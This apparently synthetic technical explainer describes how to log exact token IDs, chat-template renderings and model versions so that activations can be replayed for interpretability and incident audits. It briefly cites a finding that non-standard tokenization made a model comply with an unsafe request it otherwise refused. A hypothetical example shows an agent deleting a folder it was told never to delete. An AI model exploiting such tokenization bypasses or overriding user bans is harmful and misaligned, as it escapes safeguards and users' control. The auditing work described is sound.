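# Logging exact model inputs so that activations can be recomputed and analysed later

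## What activations are and why saved input is enough to recompute them

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which form one vector for each layer at each position in the text. The software that serves a model to users normally discards activations soon after use.

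Researchers often want to recover activations after a model has run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a model's internal computations relate to its behaviour. People tend to discover the behaviour that most needs explaining, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, from a transcript after it has happened.

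Activations can be analysed later even if nobody stored them. A standard language model computes them from its weights (the numbers set by training) and the tokens it receives. Anyone who kept both can run the same tokens through the same model again and read the activations, which is called replay. Keeping the tokens is the harder part, because an ordinary log holds the messages that people and programs exchanged with the model, and messages go through several steps before they become tokens.

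### From a chat message to a sampled token

The model card for Microsoft's phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, contains a short example request, which an application holds as two messages. The system message, which sets the model's role, reads "You are a medieval knight and must provide explanations to modern people." The user message reads "How should I explain the Internet?" A list of messages like this, each labelled with a role such as system or user, is called a message history. In a longer exchange, it also includes the model's earlier replies and any tool output.

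Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains software for running them, explains in *Chat templates* that all causal language models, including chat models, continue a sequence of tokens. The network cannot take a list of messages as input, so a program called a chat template turns the history into one string, the rendered prompt. For Phi-4, this string begins with a marker for the start of a message, followed by the word "system", a separator, the message text and an end marker. The user message follows in the same format. The string ends with the opening of a third message, which has the role "assistant" and no text yet. Hugging Face warns that without this opening, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

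Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were fine-tuned from the same base model but use different chat templates. The first puts instruction markers around each user message, and the second puts a role marker before each message. According to Hugging Face, both would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with an integer, its token ID. Hugging Face's *Jinja*, the documentation of a small program for rendering templates, shows a three-message chat for Mistral-7B-Instruct as a list of 49 token IDs. The greeting "Hello, how are you?" accounts for six of them, one for each word and punctuation mark: 22557, 28725, 910, 460, 368 and 28804. The word "I" has the ID 28737 where it directly follows a marker and 315 where it follows a space, so a difference that a reader would hardly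 notice changes the network's input.

Inside the network, each ID selects a vector from a table. In Phi-4 this vector has 5,120 numbers, and it is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Phi-4 has 40 layers, and each contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Barez and colleagues give the equations for a standard layer, leaving out the normalisation steps. For a single position t in a model that writes from left to right, they become:

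a(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + Attn( h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, t) )

h(ℓ, t) = a(ℓ, t) + MLP( a(ℓ, t) )

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ, t) is its value halfway through the layer. Since every step is an addition, the vector after layer 40 equals the starting vector plus the outputs of the 40 attention modules and 40 MLPs at that position.

The model converts the final vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each of the 100,352 entries in Phi-4's vocabulary. The scores give probabilities, from which the serving software draws one token. It appends that token to the sequence and repeats the process until the model produces a stop token.

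### Why later tokens cannot change earlier activations

The attention term above takes in positions 1 to t and nothing after t. Causal attention imposes this restriction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the operation as

softmax( QKᵀ / √d + M ) V

where Q, K and V are queries, keys and values, three sets of vectors that the model computes from the residual stream, and d is the length of a key. The match between one position's query and another position's key determines how much of the other position's value flows in. M is the mask. It adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, and the softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero. Position 5 can draw on positions 1 to 5, and position 6 contributes nothing to it.

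The rest follows layer by layer. The starting vector at position t depends only on token t and on its place in the sequence. Suppose that, after some layer, the vector at every position depends only on the tokens up to that position. In the next layer, attention at position t combines vectors from positions 1 to t, all of which depend on tokens 1 to t at most, and the MLP uses the vector at t alone. The property therefore carries over from each layer to the next, all the way up. With h(t) for all the activations at position t:

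h(t) = f(weights, tokens 1…t)

Earlier conversations are not part of this formula either. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Van Duijn and his co-authors describe language models as functions without memory. A model retains nothing from one call to the next. If a chatbot appears to remember, the harness (the software that builds the model's prompts and runs its tools) has put the earlier text back into the prompt. The tokens of a single call are therefore a complete record of what the model received in that call.

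Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all positions of the prompt in parallel in one pass. In decode, it produces new tokens one at a time. The software caches the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them for every new token, which is safe only because later tokens cannot change them. A comment in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a source code listing from the interpretability library TransformerLens, describes these keys and values as "the only way that past activations will affect the final logits".

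A replay joins the prompt and the response into one sequence and processes it in a single pass. Feeding a model a fixed continuation instead of letting it sample a new one is called teacher forcing. The term comes from training, where the model predicts each item from the true history. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a work on video generation, describes the method's main advantage, that causal masks allow a complete sequence to be processed in parallel, and a known drawback, that the model gets no practice with its own mistakes. This drawback does not arise in replay, because the forced text is the model's own output, including any mistakes.

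At each position of the response, the replay uses the same weights and preceding tokens as the original run, so it recovers the same activations, up to rounding. It does not need to repeat the random sampling, because the temperature and random seed affect the activations only through which tokens are drawn, and the record already contains those tokens. Asking the model the same question again samples a new response, which will often differ from the original and have different activations.

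*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) routinely uses this method. Its experiments generate up to 512 tokens, then run a teacher-forced pass over the prompt and completion together and save the final-layer vector at each position. The stated reason for the second pass is to avoid ambiguities in what the software returns at each step of generation.

The activations behind the choice of token t+1 are at position t, so the series of saved vectors begins at the last token of the prompt, where the model computed its probabilities for the first response token. A replay also produces a vector for the last response token, which the original run usually did not, because generation stops once the software has drawn that token and before the model processes it.

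Some architectures loosen the causal mask, so the formula has to change for them. Under prefix-LM attention, prompt tokens attend to each other in both directions while the output stays causal. *Project Ariadne* (2026) tested this in a model that plans chemical syntheses, found no overall benefit and kept the causal mask. *BOS Summary* (2026) makes a smaller change, letting only the first token, which marks the beginning of the sequence, attend to the entire prompt at one layer during prefill.

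Replay still works for such models if it applies the same mask and the record shows where the prompt ended. If the first token could also attend to the response during replay, its vector would depend on text that did not exist when the model first computed it, and the error would spread to later positions that attend to that token.

The tokens are enough to recompute the main model's activations, but not the internal states of a draft head, a small add-on that guesses several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them together. A draft head works in cycles, and *GrowMTP* (2026) shows that its states depend on where each cycle began. The final response does not contain that information, so recomputing these states also requires a log of the cycles.

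### Reading activations with TransformerLens

Ordinary model code makes activations much harder to access than weights. Several tools make activations easier to access, including TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research that dates from 2022. Neel Nanda wrote it after he left Anthropic's interpretability team, tried to do independent research, and found plenty of open software for using or training models but very little for examining their internals. He took much of the design from Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built at Anthropic. The library now loads more than 9,000 open models from over 50 architecture families.

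TransformerLens uses hook points, which are named places in the network that normally pass their input through unchanged. A researcher can attach a function to any hook point to copy, edit or replace the activation there. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* calls `run_with_cache` the simplest way to use them. This command runs the model once on an input and returns the logits and a dictionary of activations keyed by name. For example, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` holds the residual stream after block 5 at every position (block 5 is the sixth layer, since counting starts at 0). A filter limits the dictionary to the entries the researcher wants.

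The library accepts either text or token IDs, and the choice affects replay. It runs token IDs as given, but it tokenizes text again and by default adds a beginning-of-sequence token at the start, even for models trained without one.

### What it would cost to store the activations instead

A developer could avoid replay by saving the activations during the original run. The sizes involved argue against doing this routinely. According to the configuration file that Hugging Face hosts for Phi-4, the model has 40 layers of width 5,120 and uses two bytes per number. One token's residual stream then takes 40 × 5,120 × 2 = 409,600 bytes, or about 0.41 MB. A token ID fits in four bytes. (Two would be too few, since they can distinguish only 65,536 values and the vocabulary is larger.)

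| What the log keeps, for Phi-4 | Per token | For 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | 4 bytes | 40 KB |
| Residual stream after one layer | 10 KB | 102 MB |
| Residual stream after all 40 layers | 0.41 MB | 4.1 GB |
| Hidden values inside all 40 MLPs | 1.4 MB | 14.3 GB |

The residual stream takes up about 100,000 times as much space as the tokens that determine it. Attention weights take up even more for long sequences, because their number grows with the square of the sequence length. With 40 heads (parallel attention units) in each of 40 layers, a sequence of 10,000 tokens produces about 160 GB of attention weights, excluding the zeros that the mask creates.

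Recomputing activations also requires the model's weights, which are roughly 28 GB for a model of this size, but one copy is enough for all transcripts. Seven 10,000-token transcripts stored with their residual streams would take up more space than the weights.

Saving tokens instead of activations takes less storage, but each replay requires another pass through the model. Replay also comes too late for a monitor that has to stop a harmful action while the model is still writing. Storing activations can make sense for someone who knows in advance which layer will matter, because 102 MB for a long transcript is manageable. An investigator looking into an unexpected incident months later will rarely have known which layer to store, but with saved tokens they can still choose any layer.

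### Conditions for a faithful replay

The formula h(t) = f(weights, tokens 1…t) also shows what can go wrong. A replay recovers the original activations if it has:

1. The same tokens. Every ID must match, in the same order, including the markers that the chat template added. If the first wrong token is at position 50, the activations at positions 1 to 49 are still correct and everything from position 50 onwards is suspect.
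2. The same weights. They must belong to the exact version of the model that handled the request. If a developer has updated the model under an unchanged name, the replay will run without any error and return the activations of a different network.
3. The same computation. The mask, the position encoding and the treatment of normalisation all belong to f. The older loading method in TransformerLens rewrites the weights by default, folding part of the normalisation into them and centring them, so its activations differ from those of Hugging Face's own code for identical tokens. The method that version 3 of the library recommends leaves the weights as they are, and its activations match. Numerical precision and hardware belong here too, and they are the source of the small rounding differences that remain when everything else agrees.

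## What counts as the exact input to a model

A replay needs every token ID to match the original. The team behind Agent Lightning, a Microsoft Research framework for training agents, wrote *No More Retokenization Drift* (2025) for the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The post reports that most agents call a model through interfaces that historically returned only text. Developers therefore tend to log text, at whatever stage of processing was convenient.

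An exact input record is a log that lets someone determine, without guessing, which token IDs went into a model call and which model received them. Logs fall into roughly five levels, from an application's fill-in template to the token IDs themselves.

### Five levels of record

The least exact log holds a prompt template and its variables. This template is the application's own text with gaps to fill, such as a weather question with a gap for the city, and is separate from the model's chat template. The documentation for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, has a similar example, which asks about the temperature in San Francisco and ends with "Current Date: 2024-09-30." If an application fills in the date automatically but logs only the template's name and the city, requests for the same city on different days leave identical records. The log also doesn't show later changes to the template's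 wording.

The chat transcript a user sees leaves out the system message, the tool definitions, the tool calls and their results, and often the reasoning that some models write before an answer. These can make up much of the input. According to Qwen's *核心概念* ("core concepts"), Qwen3's chat template writes instructions and a JSON description of each available tool into the system turn. An assistant with a tool for deleting files therefore has a different input from one with no tools, but if both greet the user in the same words, their transcripts are identical.

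A harness sends the server the full message history with tool definitions. This history contains the hidden messages, but it does not determine the string that the model receives, which also depends on the chat template and its settings. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) prints the 40 token IDs that result from two short messages, "What's 2+2?" and "4.", with a Qwen2.5 model. The first 21 encode a system turn that neither message contains. Qwen2.5's template adds a default system message identifying the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, whereas Qwen3's template adds none, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025).

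Settings can also change the input. If a developer turns off thinking in Qwen3, the template ends the prompt with an empty thinking block, so the same message history can produce two different inputs. An unofficial template in Hugging Face's *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM* accepts a level of reasoning effort and inserts a matching instruction into the system turn. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system for training models in which the agent sends messages and the server determines how they become tokens.

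A rendered prompt preserves the wording and the markers, and loses only the boundaries between tokens. For example, the string "Hello" may have reached the model as one token or as "Hel" followed by "lo" (*No Token Left Behind*, by LMSYS, an organisation that develops open software for running and training models). *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) reports three responses in which Llama-3.1-8B spelled out a control marker, such as the one that closes a message header, in ordinary tokens. Tokenizing the text again produced the real marker.

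Token IDs are enough to recompute a text-only model's activations, provided that the log also identifies the weights. They are not enough for a model that accepts images, because an image enters the sequence as a run of identical placeholder tokens. Two photographs of the same size can therefore produce the same IDs.

### How retokenization changes token IDs

Retokenization drift is a change in token IDs when software decodes generated tokens into text and then tokenizes the text again. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a trainer adjusts the weights to make the tokens behind successful attempts more likely. To do this, the trainer has to know which tokens the model sampled. The Agent Lightning team's post on the vLLM blog gives three reasons why a trainer may end up with different tokens.

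A word can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model may generate "HAVING" as H + AVING, while the tokenizer later splits the same word into HAV + ING. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging frequent pairs of smaller ones. It always produces the same tokens for the same text, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, but many other token sequences decode to that text, and their number grows exponentially with its length. The model can generate any of these sequences because the softmax gives every possible token sequence a probability above zero, though *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that each non-standard sequence typically has a small probability.

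Tool calls go through an additional conversion. The model writes a call as text, and the server parses this text into a structured object because the interface requires one. For the next prompt, the server turns the object back into text. These conversions can change spaces and line breaks. Some parsers also correct invalid JSON, which is a serious problem for anyone studying the model's mistakes because the log then contains a valid call where the model wrote a faulty one.

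Different programs may also use different chat templates for the same model. vLLM has several for one Llama model, and Hugging Face's library has one. A researcher who takes a message history from a vLLM server and renders it with Hugging Face's library may get different tokens from those the model received, even if the log is complete. Templates change between model versions too. According to vLLM's reference for the code that separates reasoning from answers, earlier Qwen models generated the marker that opens the thinking block, but from Qwen3.5 onwards the template includes it in the prompt.

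Dong and Qin measured how often non-standard splits occur. They sampled four open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, taking eight responses to each of 256 prompts, then decoded and re-encoded every response. Re-encoding changed the tokens in 4.1% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's responses to mathematical word problems, or 5.2% with a chat template. No other combination of model and task exceeded 0.39%. An affected response differed in 2.6 tokens on average, and at most 0.08% of tokens changed in any setting. Usually the tokenizer merged tokens that the model had generated separately.

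These responses had at most 200 tokens, and agents write much more. If every stretch of 200 tokens had an independent 0.39% chance of a change, about 18% of 10,000-token transcripts would contain at least one. At 5.2%, the share would be about 93%. This is a rough extrapolation from small models, but it suggests that an agent's log can easily contain a few wrong splits.

Dong and Qin also looked at the other two causes in a few cases they constructed. Reapplying a chat template changed the text in four of six cases, and rewriting a tool call changed it in all nine. These causes alter the text itself as well as how it is split into tokens.

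### Why a training problem matters for activation analysis

A trainer that works from a log runs the recorded tokens through the network in a teacher-forced pass, much as a researcher does when replaying one, but reads the log-probability of each sampled token instead of the residual stream. LMSYS warns that a token's probability can diverge dramatically if the preceding tokens differ slightly, even when the weights are the same. Because the probability is computed from the residual stream, such a change means that the residual stream has changed too.

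A trainer might notice the wrong tokens by comparing the recomputed probabilities with those the serving software returned. The training itself may also go wrong, as in Hugging Face's post, which describes loss spikes with no obvious cause and an eventual shape mismatch error. But a researcher who replays the wrong tokens gets vectors of the right size and no warning. If the tokenizer has merged Hel and lo into one token, every later token moves one place earlier, and an index that pointed to one of them now points to the token after it.

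*Broken Tokens?* found that models' performance on ordinary tasks is fairly robust to non-standard splits in their input. This robustness differs between languages, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026). Both works compare what models write, and similar answers can come from different activations. A non-standard split can also change the answer. Dong and Qin cite work by Geh and colleagues (2025) in which a model refused an unsafe request under the standard split but complied under a non-standard one. A researcher who tokenized that request again would get the standard split and recompute the activations that precede a refusal, although the model had complied.

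Dong and Qin's experiments give indirect evidence that the location of a changed token split matters. On a three-digit addition task, splitting one token near the start of each response changed the resulting training update 1.65 times as much as splitting one near the end. They measured updates to the weights, not activations, and early tokens differ from late ones in more than position. Still, a changed split probably has little effect on an average over a long transcript but a serious effect on a study of one word.

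### Chat templates that rewrite earlier turns

Chat templates can cause much larger errors, because many servers reapply them to the entire message history at every call. The template may then treat an old message differently than before.

Reasoning is the most important case. The default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove the model's reasoning from before the last user message and keep any reasoning after it. Qwen3's template finds this boundary by searching backwards for a user turn that is not a tool result. Qwen recommends this removal for Qwen3, and it saves tokens and stops old reasoning from affecting new tasks. The model's input therefore includes its earlier reasoning during a series of tool calls, but no longer does once the user sends another message.

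Harnesses can move the boundary by accident. LMSYS gives the example of Terminus-2, which returns terminal output to the model in messages with the role "user". Other harnesses use this role for error notices such as "Parse failed". The template treats each of these messages as a new question and deletes the reasoning before it, even in the middle of a task.

The same model can be run with its earlier reasoning kept in the prompt or removed, so its name alone doesn't show which was done. Thinking Machines' *Sequence Extension*, part of the documentation for a training service, describes a setting for this, and Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains models, calls the two modes "preserved" and "interleaved". The choice can affect the model's behaviour. Arcee AI, a model developer, tells users to return earlier reasoning with every message history. Without it, the model may write a tool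 call inside its next thinking block, where the harness does not find it.

Templates also make smaller changes when they render old messages again. In an LMSYS example, a model generates a call to a command-line tool as compact JSON:

`{"name":"bash","arguments":{"cmd":"ls"}}`

The next prompt contains the same call with a space after each comma and colon:

`{"name": "bash", "arguments": {"cmd": "ls"}}`

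Qwen3 stops generating at the end-of-turn marker, but its template adds a newline after the marker, so the next prompt contains a token that the model did not produce. GLM-4.7 ends its turn by generating the marker that opens the next message. If that message has a different role from the one the marker indicates, the training system Miles replaces the marker.

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* describes a property that rules out one kind of rewriting. A chat template is prefix-preserving for tool messages if adding a tool result after a tool call extends the earlier token sequence without changing any of it:

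tokens(history + tool result) starts with tokens(history)

The post includes a twelve-line test that renders a dummy conversation with and without the tool result and compares the tokens. Of 19 model families, only the original Qwen3 failed. If a tool call comes last and has no reasoning, Qwen3's template places an empty thinking block before it. The block disappears once a tool result follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

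The property deliberately excludes new user messages, so a template can pass the test and still delete old reasoning when the user asks another question. The test also compares two renderings only with each other, not with what the model generated. LMSYS uses a stricter standard, Token-In-Token-Out, which requires the prompt and response of one call to together form an exact prefix of the next prompt. The extra spaces in a tool call violate this standard even if the template passes Hugging Face's test.

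Breaks of this kind are common in agents. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, trained a coding agent and joined its calls wherever one exactly continued the last. Only 36% of task attempts formed a single sequence, and the average attempt produced 2.4. In most attempts, therefore, no single token sequence contained everything the model had processed. Retokenization causes some of these breaks, and harnesses cause others when they summarise the context or start subagents, which are separate model runs for parts of a task.

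### A two-turn exchange with Qwen3

This example shows how these changes combine. The wording is fictional, but the format follows Qwen's documentation and the template code that Hugging Face hosts for Qwen3-8B. The harness gives the model a calculator named `calc`. The user asks "What is 17 times 24?" and later "And half of that?" This takes three model calls, because the model must run again after the calculator returns a result. In the table, "prompt" marks text that the model received in a call, and "generated" marks text that it produced. Each prompt also ends with the opening of an assistant turn.

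| Part of the sequence | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Transcript rendered at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System turn with tool instructions and a description of `calc` | prompt | prompt | prompt | present |
| "What is 17 times 24?" | prompt | prompt | prompt | present |
| Thinking: "I should use the calculator." | generated | prompt | absent | absent |
| Call to `calc` with the expression 17*24 | generated, without spaces in the JSON | prompt, with spaces | prompt, with spaces | present, with spaces |
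| Newline after the end-of-turn marker | – | prompt | prompt | present |
| Calculator result: 408 | – | prompt | prompt | present |
| Thinking: "The tool returned 408." | – | generated | absent | absent |
| "The answer is 408." | – | generated | prompt | present |
| "And half of that?" | – | – | prompt | present |
| Thinking: "Half of 408 is 204." | – | – | generated | present |
| "204." | – | – | generated | present |

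In call 2, the prompt still contains the first thinking block if the harness sent it back, because the template does not treat a calculator result as a new question. The second question in call 3 is a real user message, so the template removes both earlier thinking blocks.

Suppose a researcher later wants to know why the model used the calculator, and replays the transcript rendered at the end. The activations are correct up to the opening of the first assistant turn. The original sequence continues with the model's thinking, but the transcript goes straight to the tool call, so the activations there are computed without that thinking. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) might detect no plan at the tool call, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model never had one.

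The same transcript is nearly right for call 3. It contains the prompt the model received and the response it gave, though the response may split into tokens differently. A transcript rendered at the end can therefore be adequate for the last call but misrepresent the earlier ones.

Rendering the logged messages with the chat template is less reliable if the log has also lost the reasoning. A discussion on the Hugging Face page for Qwen3-8B includes the token IDs of a four-message chat without any reasoning. The template puts four tokens for an empty thinking block before the last reply, "I'm good", and none before the first, "Hello user". Rendering a log that lacks the reasoning would likewise add an empty block to call 3, where the model had worked out that half of 408 is 204.

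The model generated the compact JSON tool call in call 1 and received the spaced version in call 2, so each version is correct for its own call. A log therefore has to keep each call's token IDs separately, or at least not replace one version with the other. He and colleagues describe two training frameworks, AReaL and verl Uni-Agent, that do replace them. When a new request contains an earlier response, the frameworks insert the originally sampled tokens into their copy of the prompt. If those tokens differ from the ones in the actual request, the recorded prompt is one the model never received, even though it consists entirely of token IDs.

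Miles avoids the conflict by changing what the model receives. Its server keeps one list of token IDs for each task, appends only the tokens of new messages, and runs the model on that list, so the stored tokens are the same as the input.

### Inputs that the text leaves out

A complete list of token IDs may not be enough when the prompt includes an image. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* gives the example of a user who asks "What's in this image?" The prompt becomes 50 tokens, of which 41 are the same placeholder. During prefill, the software replaces the placeholders with vectors computed from the preprocessed image. These vectors are part of the model's input, but the token IDs contain almost no information about them.

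NVIDIA's *Multimodal KV Routing* describes routing software in which the number of placeholders depends only on the width and height of the image. The software identifies an image by its web address by default. A log that did the same would lose the input if someone later changed the file at that address.

A prefix cache stores the attention keys and values of a prompt so that the server can reuse them when another request begins the same way. According to Red Hat (2025), the cache in an earlier version of vLLM compared only token IDs, so two requests with different images could be treated as identical, and the second would receive results computed for the first. vLLM now also compares a hash of the image (a short code computed from its contents) and the identity of any LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies the model). Because the cache stores activations, the list of what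 it must compare is a useful guide to what a log must keep.

A chat template can insert the current date into the prompt after the application has written its log, so the same message history produces a different prompt each day. Someone who renders that history a year later will give the model the date of the replay, unless they know the original date and set it by hand.

Harnesses also shorten the context. The coding agents Claude Code, aider and Codex replace dozens of earlier turns with a short summary when a conversation approaches the model's length limit, as Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* explains. A subagent may produce a long record of its work and pass only a summary to the main agent. *Polar* (2026), which describes a system for training agents inside existing harnesses, notes that a harness may inject or replace context between calls.

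When a harness replaces earlier messages with a summary, the visible transcript can contain more than the model received. Suppose a user's first message tells a coding agent never to delete a certain folder, the summary omits this instruction, and the agent later deletes the folder. Replaying the full transcript would put the instruction back into the input. Researchers might then find the ban represented in the recomputed activations and wrongly conclude that the model represented it when it issued the command, although the ban was no longer in its context.

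## What to record and where to record it

An application assembles the messages for a model call and sends them to an inference server, which turns them into tokens and runs the model. Many systems also have a proxy, a program that forwards requests from the application to the server. Developers can record calls at any of these points, and each gives access to different information.

| Information | Application | Proxy | Inference server |
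|---|---|---|---|
| Tool runs, context edits, subagents | yes | only what appears in the messages | only what appears in the prompt |
| Which calls belong to one task | yes | if the application labels them | if the application labels them |
| Prompt and output token IDs | if the server returns them | if the server returns them or the proxy does the tokenizing | yes |
| Weights, adapter, precision | usually just a model name | usually just a model name | yes |
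| Server defaults, steering set by the operator | no | no | yes |

### Application, proxy and server

A recorder in the application can log why a call happened, for example that a subagent made it or that the harness had just replaced forty messages with a summary. Unless the server returns tokens, the recorder can log the model's input only as messages.

NVIDIA's *Model-Call Capture* documents a proxy recorder in NeMo Gym, software for training and evaluating agents. Agents send requests to a Gym server, which passes them on to the model. Recording at the server works for many different agents. The log includes any tool calls and results that appear in the messages, but not the execution of the tools, context compaction or the structure of subagents. Calls are not recorded if they go directly to an outside provider or if their address lacks the ID of the task attempt.

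If Gym fails to write a record, it logs the failure and lets the model call continue, so a capture problem does not stop an experiment. It also tries to mark the gap, since a missing record would otherwise look the same as a call that never happened.

A proxy that only forwards messages doesn't get token IDs. NVIDIA's sample record of a call to GPT-4.1 contains the user's message and a count of 94 input tokens, but not the tokens themselves.

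The server has both the tokens and settings that the other two points can miss. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the server by default applies the sampling settings in a model's `generation_config.json` file, so a request that sets no temperature may run with one that the model's developer chose. A request can also make vLLM cut the prompt to a fixed number of tokens, from the left or the right, in which case the application's log would contain text that the model never received.

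Someone who runs an open model can combine server logs of the tokens and model details with application logs of a task ID and the reason for any change to the context. A customer of a closed model can usually log only at the application and the proxy.

### What Inspect records

Inspect is open-source evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and it records calls in the application. It writes a "model event" for each one. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the fields of this event:

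- the model's name and its role in the evaluation
- the input, as a list of messages
- the available tools, and any instruction about which to prefer
- the generation settings
- the output, any error and the number of retries
- whether Inspect read the output from a cache or wrote it to one
- the raw request and response exchanged with the provider
- the completion time and the working time

None of these fields is for token IDs. The cache field matters for replay because it shows whether Inspect took an answer from its cache. If it did, the model did not run for that event, and the activations that produced the answer belong to an earlier call.

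The raw request and response are the closest thing in the event to an exact record, but Inspect usually discards them. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps them only for the first few calls to each model and for every call that ends in an error, which is enough to check that requests have the expected form. The flag `--log-model-api` keeps them for all calls, and `--no-log-model-api` keeps them only for errors. If an agent does something unexpected at its 150th call and no error occurs, the default log will contain that call's messages but not the raw request.

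Keeping every raw call doesn't capture token IDs if the provider returns only text. For a model on a vLLM server, an evaluator can request them with an extra parameter, which Inspect can pass on, and the raw response should then contain them. The example code for vllm-lens, a package described in PyPI's *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, requests residual stream values the same way. Checking one log before starting a long evaluation would be sensible, because the code for a particular provider can filter the raw call before Inspect stores it.

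For closed models, Inspect logs the provider's request and response IDs even when it drops the raw call. An evaluator can give these IDs to the provider, which could then look for its own record of the request, if it kept one.

UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) describes two bugs that could make an application's log differ from what happened. Until version 0.3.284, from October 2026, a logged input could change if the agent later edited a message in place, so the log might show wording written after the call. Until version 0.3.277, simultaneous requests to different models through Inspect's Hugging Face provider could all run with the model and settings of the first request. A log of the model specified in each request would have been wrong for the others, and a replay based on it would have used the wrong weights.

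### Getting token IDs from vLLM

Since version 0.10.2, vLLM's chat and completion interfaces have accepted the option `return_token_ids`. If a request sets it to true, the response also includes `prompt_token_ids`, which contains the input tokens after the server has applied the chat template, and `token_ids`, which contains the tokens the model generated. The rest of the response keeps its usual format, so existing programs continue to work.

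The Agent Lightning team developed the option with vLLM's maintainers. Agent Lightning previously had to run a modified server to get the same data, according to the vLLM blog post, but it now adds the option to every request automatically. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a similar recorder. Strands Agents' *vLLM* describes how the recorder takes both lists from the server's responses and adds them to OpenTelemetry spans, a common format for logging the steps of a program. Application logs can therefore contain exact tokens if the server returns them.

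When vLLM streams a response in pieces, it sends the prompt's token IDs only with the first piece, and each piece contains only the new output tokens. A recorder that keeps only the last piece therefore loses the prompt's token IDs and most of the output tokens. vLLM also offers `return_prompt_text`, which returns the rendered prompt as a string that is easier to read than the token IDs but doesn't replace them.

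### A token-exact proxy in Occamy-1.0

The Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes the training of Occamy-1.0, an open model for long office tasks. Its agents ran in three different harnesses, and each harness had its own rules for prompts, tools and shortening the context. The team sent every model call through one proxy, which records:

- the input and sampled token IDs
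- their log-probabilities, when training requires them
- a mask marking the tokens to train on
- the version of the model
- the task attempt, agent run, turn and segment to which the call belongs

The proxy also controls how prompts grow. Let P(t) be the token IDs of the prompt at turn t, Y(t) the tokens that the model sampled in reply, and D(t) the new content from outside the model, such as a tool result. The next prompt is then

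P(t+1) = Append( P(t), Y(t), D(t) )

As in Miles, only the new content D(t) goes through the tokenizer, so the tool call in the calculator example would keep its original tokens.

A harness that summarises or prunes the history breaks this rule by design. The proxy then closes the current segment and starts another from the new prompt. It stores the type of change, the prompts before and after the change, and the origin of any inserted summary. An investigator can use this record to find the exact call at which an instruction left the model's context.

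If a prompt changes without a declared reason, the system keeps the task attempt for auditing but excludes it from training. Excluding it does little harm because there are many other attempts to train on. Someone investigating an incident may need the very transcript that failed the check, so their log should keep the tokens of each call even when a prompt breaks the append rule.

The Accio Team also saves the state of files, services and tools, and checks a fingerprint of that state before reusing it. Recomputing activations doesn't require any of this, but a researcher would need it to have the model continue from the middle of a task and use its tools again.

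### The AgentReplay trace format

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentReplay*, recorded agents in order to compare the speed of serving systems. They write a trace as

τ = (G, X, Y, E, D)

G is a graph showing which calls depend on which, X and Y are the input and output token IDs, E is an optional list of expert selections, and D is the duration of each tool call. Each call also has a stable ID and metadata on the model, tokenizer, prompt format and sampling settings. The recorder gets the graph from the application or the software coordinating the agents, because inferring it from timestamps alone can add false dependencies between calls that ran in parallel.

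A log must contain the output tokens, because the task and settings are not enough to recover the original run, even with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token. In one experiment, an agent attempted two programming tasks 50 times each with greedy decoding. The standard deviation of the number of output tokens was 43% of the mean on the first task and 103% on the second. In 31 of the 50 runs of the second task, the agent got stuck in loops that made no progress. Small numerical differences can change which token scores highest, and one different token can lead the agent to take different actions.

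E applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Pan and colleagues note that identical tokens can go to different experts when numerical differences change the router's scores. Each of the 40 layers in their test model has 256 experts and uses eight per token. Storing the selections at one byte each takes 40 × 8 = 320 bytes per token, which is 80 times the size of a four-byte token ID but far smaller than the residual stream.

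A trace in this format can reproduce a serving system's workload without fully identifying the model's computation, so a record for interpretability needs more fields. The format doesn't require log-probabilities, for example, and Pan and colleagues do not aim for identical activations.

### A sample record for one call

The record below is for call 2 of the calculator exchange, in which Qwen3-8B received the result 408 and answered the user. The values are illustrative.

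| Field | Example | What can go wrong in a replay without it |
|---|---|---|
| Call ID | calc-7/2 | A network retry looks like a second action by the model. |
| Parent call | calc-7/1; first 243 tokens shared | The researcher follows the wrong branch of the task. |
| Reason for any change to earlier tokens | template re-rendered the tool call | A change of spacing is hard to distinguish from a deleted instruction. |
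| Prompt token IDs | 151644, 8948, 198, … (312 tokens) | Activations from the first wrong token onwards are unreliable. |
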